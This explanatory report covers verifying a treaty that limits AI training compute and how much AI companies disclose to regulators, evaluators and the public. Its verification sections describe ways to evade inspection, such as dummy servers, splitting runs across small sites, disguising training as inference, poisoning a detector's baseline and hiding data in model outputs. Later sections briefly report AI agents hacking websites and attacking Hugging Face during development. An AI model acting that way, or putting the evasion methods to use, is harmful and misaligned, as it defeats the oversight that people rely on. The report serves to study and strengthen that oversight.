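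Inspectors would still have to check that the chips are at the locations listed in the register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares several ways to do this for American export controls, and these methods could also serve a treaty. The most direct is to visit a data centre and read the serial numbers. But in 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme that used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, so inspectors should also check that the machines work.

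An inspector can check a particular chip without entering the building by asking the owner to send it to a nearby embassy within a day or two. If 10% of the registered chips had secretly gone elsewhere, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

Another method is to send the chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and Nvidia is already developing the technology. This method reveals only the chip's rough location, but someone who controlled the network or the servers could interfere with the timing.

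Chips sold before the register existed are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, far more than the 3,200 needed for the forbidden run.

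Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings that small. A site with 3,200 chips would draw only about 4.5 megawatts, and its cooling equipment might look like a hospital's.

A developer could also split the run between many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had demand as steady as a training site's. Electricity companies could therefore spot most undisguised sites. The Canadian utility BC Hydro cut power theft by cannabis growers, many of whom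 used about as much power as 16 chips would, by more than 80%. It did so by comparing the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded.

This method can't find a site that shares a meter with a large factory, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make. But splitting a run gives inspectors more chances to find it. The forbidden run would need at least 200 sites, each with 16 chips, for three months. If each site independently had a 1.5% chance of being found, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

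Monitoring the grid should work better against a private company than against a government, which could falsify its own electricity records.

### Learning what the chips are doing

A chip's electricity use can help show whether it is training a model or only running a finished one, which is called inference. In each step of training, the chip runs the model on some data, calculates how to improve the weights, and updates them. The update depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference doesn't include this update.

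In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

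They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current a GPU draws can reveal undeclared training. The inspector records only the declared work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious, so nobody has to guess how a cheat might disguise training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 GPU. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training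 hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results come from one chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights. If each chip in a 100,000-chip data centre set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 270,000 a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a similar idea to the power use of a whole data centre, but tests it only on simulated data.

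Kimpson's method is most vulnerable while the declared work is being recorded. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work, the detector may raise constant alarms, which would expose the mistake. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all the training that was hardest to spot, without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the detector on well-hidden training.

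A current probe can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights. Their own detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements, so a company could reasonably insist on a slower probe. They did not test how well a slower probe would protect a model.

### How much work can a power meter miss?

Every operation uses energy, so a meter might also show how much work a chip has done, but only roughly, because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found a 25-fold range on Nvidia's older A100 chip, mainly because some number formats take much more energy than others. A company could do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the inspector assume that they took more energy, and use the difference for hidden work.

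The most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of

h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + b and (1 − h)γ

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation.
- r_hidden is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.
- b is an allowance for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle.
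- γ is how many times faster the chip can do hidden operations than declared ones.

The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by time. Suppose the inspector knows which number format the declared work uses. On the A100, a declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules and a hidden one uses at least 0.51, while b is 0.26 and γ is 2. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, both expressions come to about 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

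This is a worst case that a real chip may never reach, but the researchers found a way to hide 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions apply. A company with 100,000 chips could still hide at least seven forbidden runs a year. Power measurements therefore seem better for recognising training than for counting operations.

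### Recording now and recomputing later

Instead of reading all of a company's code and data, an inspector could have the company seal a record of its work and then check random samples later:

1. The company sends all data entering or leaving the data centre through a gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of each block of data, which is a short code that acts as a fingerprint. Changing any part of the data changes the hash, and there is no practical way to find different data with the same hash.
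3. The inspector receives the hashes and notes the time, while the company keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure verification centre.
5. The centre recalculates the hashes. If they match, it reruns the declared work and compares the results.
6. The inspector learns only whether the records passed.

The hashes are a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the company's records without revealing them. The company could still record false data at the start, but it could not replace any records after learning which ones the inspector had chosen. False records in the sample would go undetected only if they matched the results of the rerun.

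The number of checks depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total amount of data. Suppose the records divide a company's chip time into equal slices, and the company does one forbidden run in a year:

| Company's chips | Share of slices that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 36 |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 3,744 |

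Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for this purpose. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre and give each side a copy of the signal:

| Part of the gateway | Who has to trust it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that calculates the hashes | The inspector | The company recalculates the hashes and sees everything sent to the inspector |
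| Device that sends the hashes at fixed times, so that their timing carries no hidden message | The company | The inspector compares the hashes that went in with those that came out |
| Random numbers that overwrite spare fields in the data, where someone could hide a message | Each side trusts its own number generator | Both sides commit to a number before either reveals one, then combine the two |

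The gateway is meant to stop the company from getting a secretly trained model out of the data centre unnoticed. It works only if inspectors make sure there is no other way out, and it cannot detect the secret training itself.

The verification centre's largest remaining gap comes from small rounding differences between runs of the same AI model. The centre must tolerate these differences, so a company could hide about a tenth of a bit of data in each token, or piece of text, the model generates. At that rate, 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Developers could close most of this gap by making their models' calculations exactly repeatable, which DeepSeek has reportedly done with little loss of speed.

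Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested one in hardware. The verification centre may be harder to provide, because it would handle valuable secrets from both countries. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

### Can the chip prove what it ran?

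A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs code privately. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its software is genuine, then uses the key to sign a report identifying the code. An inspector who checks the signature can confirm that the chip ran an approved program, such as one that counts training operations, without seeing the model or data.

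Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, but it mainly protects a customer's data from the company that owns the computer. Under a treaty, the owner might be the one cheating and would have years of physical access to the chip. Attackers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older version of this technology for ordinary processors. The Chinese government would also have to trust that an American chip had no back door.

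According to a 2025 source cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the feature did not yet work across several AI chips, though Nvidia planned to add this. The forbidden run uses thousands of chips, so an inspector would need proof for all of them and for the connections between them.

### Can mathematics replace the inspector?

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a chip. The company commits to its model and data, then produces a mathematical proof that a particular calculation on them gave a particular result. In principle, it could prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations and reveal nothing else. Researchers have produced such proofs for training and inference, but Ansari cites a 2023 judgement that they are too inefficient for large training runs.

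*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge checking is not always possible when the answer depends on an outside judgement or experiment. Suppose a company claims that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. A partner who wants to confirm this with the laboratory has to know the molecule in order to submit it. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can instead prove to the partner that it holds a valid signature, without revealing the molecule.

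Counting operations is ordinary arithmetic, so this result does not rule out proving the count privately. The result matters more for a rule that a model must be judged safe by human testers. The testers could sign their verdict, but they would have to see whatever they were judging.

Neither a trusted execution environment nor a zero-knowledge proof can show that a company did nothing beyond the run it declared. Even a perfect proof about that run gives no information about a second run on chips the inspector doesn't know about. Inspectors would still need a register of chips and a way to account for every chip's time.

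### Small disclosures add up

Even without AI, inspectors could learn a secret by combining disclosures that are harmless on their own. Suppose a register shows that a company has 30,000 chips in one data centre, and a power meter shows that all of them were used for training for 100 days and then stopped. An inspector could infer that the company had just finished a training run of about 10^26 operations and might soon release a new model.

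Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If inspectors could repeatedly ask whether a training run exceeded a size they chose, ten answers could place it in one of 1,024 size ranges. A treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance, as nuclear inspectors do when they build a detector that shows only a pass or a fail.

### When will the tools be ready?

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the work done in data centres, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They envisaged using special-purpose hardware in each data centre and a verification centre that both sides had checked. In reaching this view, they assumed that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss and that algorithms might improve rapidly.

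In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think companies or states could probably get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

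Layers of verification can make up for each other's weaknesses. If three independent layers each missed 40% of violations, together they would miss only 6.4%. They would miss more if all three shared a weakness, such as not covering a secret data centre.

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for checking compliance. Governments could already use site inspections and rough power monitoring, and could soon have chip registers and location checks. Trusted execution environments, proofs of training and operation counters built into chips still needed research before a treaty could rely on them. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

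Harack and colleagues are more optimistic mainly because they do not rely on new chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Kimpson's later results make power sensors look more promising, but a test on one chip does not show that the sensors are ready for use in a treaty.

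If governments wanted an agreement sooner, inspectors could make up for the missing technology with greater physical access. They might have to live near data centres, watch the machines and read some of the code. An agreement signed now would therefore reveal more secrets than one signed in five years, which is a strong reason to develop the tools before governments need them.

### What a limit on compute misses

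As training methods improve, a dangerous model can be trained with less compute, so a hidden run can be smaller. If the compute needed falls by about two-thirds every year, a model that now takes 32,000 chips three months to train will take about 3,200 chips in two years and 320 in four. People already disagree about how much compute a training run should be allowed to use. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

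Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as developers need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. A register would remain useful for longer because it tracks each chip, however few a developer needs. Governments might also restrict research so that methods improve more slowly. Parshall uses an estimate that methods would improve by only 50% a year under a strict treaty. At that rate, the compute needed would take almost six years to fall tenfold.

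Research on better methods often needs very few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important improvements work differently at large scale, so researchers still need many chips to learn which ideas are worth using.

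Scher lists 28 measures that might help enforce limits on research, most of which monitor people and their work instead of chips. Governments could reward whistleblowers. The American financial regulator already pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A company could also let an AI system read all its code and report only signs of forbidden research. This would protect unrelated secrets, but inspectors would need to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it.

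## How much should AI companies disclose, and to whom?

Few of the tools for checking a company's claims without revealing its secrets are ready, so for now someone outside has to see some of those secrets. The company can show them to everyone, to a regulator or to embedded evaluators. A larger audience is more likely to include someone who will notice a mistake, but also someone who will misuse the information.

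| Audience | What it can check | What the disclosure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether the company's argument makes sense, and how released models behave | Everything in it, to rivals and criminals as well |
| A regulator | Whether the company obeyed the law, if the regulator has expert staff and can demand records | Secrets to officials, and to anyone who breaks into their computers |
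| Embedded evaluators | Whether internal records and staff support the company's claims | The most secrets, but to the fewest people |

The public can't test a model that a company keeps to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release a model that appeared more powerful than its best released one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

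### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can sign a code of practice that describes one way to fulfil these duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
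|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of the training data, and summaries of safety documents where the public needs them |
| Sent to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of risks from in-house use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
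| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full text for five years. The EU relies more on its regulator, the AI Office, which receives fuller reports than the public does and has a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

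The American laws may not cover some new models, and their penalties are small. Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so California's duty to report on each new frontier model may not have covered them. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in every 26 minutes. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its revenue, or $600 million.

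### What a redacted report leaves out

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. In an earlier report that year, Anthropic said it redacted text that could help people misuse the models or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Readers can test some parts of the August report much better than others.

The most detailed disclosure is about biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked dangerous requests didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic found the gap, it had a Claude model search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all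 but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful conversations the model missed. Reading a random sample would hardly help, because even if staff read 3,000 exchanges and found nothing, up to 133,000 of the 133 million could still be harmful. A better method is to hide known harmful conversations among the transcripts and count how many the model flags. If it flagged all 300 of 300 hidden conversations, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. An outside evaluator could run this test and publish only the percentage, so no dangerous text would have to leave the company.

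The report's argument about misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, is harder to check. Mowshowitz went through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and could find weak steps and compare them with other public facts. For example, Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to catch misbehaviour, but had not noticed three cases of its models hacking real websites during tests until OpenAI's troubles prompted a review. He found several other claims hard to evaluate from outside because they depended on the company's own experience.

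Anthropic also removed one incident from the report entirely. It had asked an instance of Claude with access to internal messages and documents to review a draft for omissions. Claude judged the incident among the most informative about how well the models were aligned and argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report without the incident. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this criticism is specific enough for a human evaluator to check.

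In the public version of its section on AI research, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

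### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside companies because dangers can arise long before a model is finished. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Such tests couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

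Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools and have a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

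Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can still redact some of the evidence. These terms are better than those under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That earlier agreement let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing.

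METR's most detailed findings come from a study it began in August, before the October announcement, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that the evaluators saw internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and questioned researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The evaluators did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

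Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for training runs, so model progress may not speed up by the same amount.

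Readers can't narrow METR's wide range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked the company about the redactions, but it refused to give the committee the missing material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

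Other METR reports lost much less to redaction. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside four companies, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions it discloses. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks careful readers can interpret the published evidence about as well as she can. These reports probably lost less because evidence of misbehaviour seldom shows a rival how to build a better model, while evidence of faster research often does.

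### Who evaluates the evaluators?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

The last benefit matters because readers should trust some evaluators' verdicts more than others. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim has a 50% chance of being true. If an evaluator endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, its endorsement raises the reader's estimate to 75%. If the evaluator is too friendly to the company and endorses 90% of true claims but 70% of false ones, the estimate rises only to 56%. A reader who never sees any evidence can't tell which kind of evaluator gave the verdict.

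An evaluator could be too lenient toward a company that pays it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

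Even so, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that was too small and crude to show much about the level of risk.

Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know about it. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

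Bank supervision is a useful comparison. In the United States, examiners from the supervising agencies work continuously inside the largest banks. Banks have to admit them, as Karpf notes, and open their records, so no bank can refuse a request the way Anthropic can. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, pays for its work with fees from all the banks it oversees, which is close to the pooled funding Anthropic favours.

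Bank examiners tell the public much less than METR does, because the law keeps most of their findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Most depositors knew nothing about them. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. AI evaluators would benefit from the right of access that bank examiners have, but copying the examiners' secrecy would be a mistake.

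### How far can an auditor trust the company?

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1:** The auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- **Level 2:** The auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole organisation, so it depends less on the company's word.
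- **Level 3:** The auditor has deeper and more continuous access, and can rule out more kinds of error and concealment.
- **Level 4:** The auditor checks continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive it.

They recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They judge Level 4 not yet feasible. At that level, the auditor would need to know that the records were genuine and that no secret project was missing from them. That would take tools such as trustworthy chip monitoring, which researchers have barely begun to test.

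METR's study of Anthropic seems closest to Level 2, since the evaluators saw a lot but worked mainly from records and interviews that the company provided. Level 2 may be enough for a company that wants to correct its own mistakes. China would probably want something close to Level 4 before it relied on an American company's promise to stop training.

### Does secrecy protect the public?

Companies often defend secrecy as a security measure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains why computer security experts distrust this defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Attackers can still find a hidden flaw, but designers who rely on secrecy tend to feel safer than they are, and fewer people look for their mistakes.

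Two failures involving Anthropic's contractor platforms support this argument. In the first, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody noticed for 11 months. In the second, a few contractors got unauthorised access to some of the company's models, and Anthropic found out only when an outsider told it.

But Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder. They object to making secrecy the main defence. They recommend graded disclosure, in which a researcher tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes it after the developer has had time to fix it. Anthropic did something similar with the filter gap, which it closed in April and disclosed in August. Publishing the details in March, while the gap was still open, might have shown a terrorist which kind of job to apply for.

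Kerckhoffs's principle is also harder to apply to AI. The user of a good cipher can publish its whole design because its security depends on a short key, which is easy to change. An AI model's safeguards have no such key, so if someone publishes a phrase that gets past them, the developer may have to retrain a filter, and similar phrases may still work.

These arguments justify hiding weaknesses for a while, but they don't apply to commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could help other developers go faster. Redacting it protects the company's profits, and may also protect the public if faster rivals would make the race more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, so an evaluator should record which one justifies each redaction. METR already lists the important evidence it could not discuss.

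### Do disclosure duties work?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can say yet whether it prevents accidents. Older disclosure laws have a mixed record. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) cites a study of 18 transparency policies in other fields, which found that public disclosures were often ineffective or even counterproductive.

Rules about AI training data can fail in three common ways. They may ask for the wrong information, the information may go unchecked, or it may not change anyone's behaviour. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data include copyrighted works, but a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs a yes-or-no answer about that book. She can't find out by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it.

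A company can also satisfy a transparency test with a very general statement. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic full marks for disclosing how it acquired its data. The company had written that it used "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from contractors and other broad categories, which is too general to help the novelist.

Disclosure can make people behave worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients by surgeon and hospital. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that surgeons responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse results. An AI company could similarly choose tests that its models were likely to pass, or change the pass mark. Before the August report, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons from AI that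 could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

Still, disclosure has had some benefits. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because it had overlooked the contractor platforms in its earlier report. Public information also helps politicians question companies. After Anthropic disclosed the hacking incidents, Casar's office wrote a letter on behalf of members of the US Congress, listing questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether those were the only incidents.

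In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed regulation, so Anthropic supported transparency laws that would produce evidence for better ones later. That was a more modest goal than preventing accidents, and he now wants compulsory testing as well.

### Match the evidence to the claim

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1% with ten people and 63% with 1,000. The benefit of telling more people shrinks once a few experts have checked the evidence. This suggests that a company should decide what evidence would support each safety claim and show that evidence to the smallest independent group able to judge it. Everyone else should learn what the claim is, who checked it, whether they agreed, and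 what kind of evidence is missing.

The smallest group should usually contain two separate teams. If each team independently misses 20% of false safety claims, together they miss 4%. If each team has ten people, adding the second raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 2%. In the British case, specialists at the government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the redacted evidence and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions, so the members of parliament would not have to see it themselves.

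This rule is a better guide to what evaluators should pass on than to what they should be allowed to see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Cotra had argued a few days earlier that companies' claims are still too vague to check in this way, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. An evaluator who doesn't yet know what to look for needs wide access from the start.

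Suppose a company says its tests show that a model can't replace the scarce experts needed to make a new biological weapon. To judge this claim, someone has to see the test questions, the model's answers and how experts scored them. A few biosecurity specialists can do that, and a regulator with the power to stop the release should learn the result. The public needs to know the threshold, any recent change to it, who did the tests and whether the specialists disagreed. Publishing the dangerous answers would add little to the public's understanding.

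If the tests instead find that a safeguard is missing, the company should tell the regulator immediately and the public once the problem is fixed. SB 53 probably doesn't require this, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases where someone has already been harmed.

Deciding how much to disclose about a new training method is harder, because the method may bear on several claims. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally good models with half the compute. If the developer claims to have stayed within a compute limit, inspectors need an account of its chips but not details of the method. If it claims that its capabilities are not growing faster than before, it can publish overall measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three: how much of a developer's AI research is done by AI, how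 well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

The developer might also claim that the method doesn't teach models to hide misbehaviour. Anthropic's August report disclosed that some training had put grading pressure on its models' reasoning, which could teach a model to write whatever scores well. Evaluators would have to read the training code to rule this out for the new method. They could then publish how much of the training had this problem without revealing the part of the method that saves compute.

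An AI company that develops a method for making models safer should publish it in enough detail for other developers to copy. The public benefits only if those developers use the method, so disclosure has to reach at least them, and in practice they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish.

Some methods make models both safer and more capable, and any developer that uses one gets both effects. A company could share such a method first with developers that have agreed to the same limits as it has, and publish it once rivals have found something similar. That would delay its use by developers outside the agreement, which may need it most.
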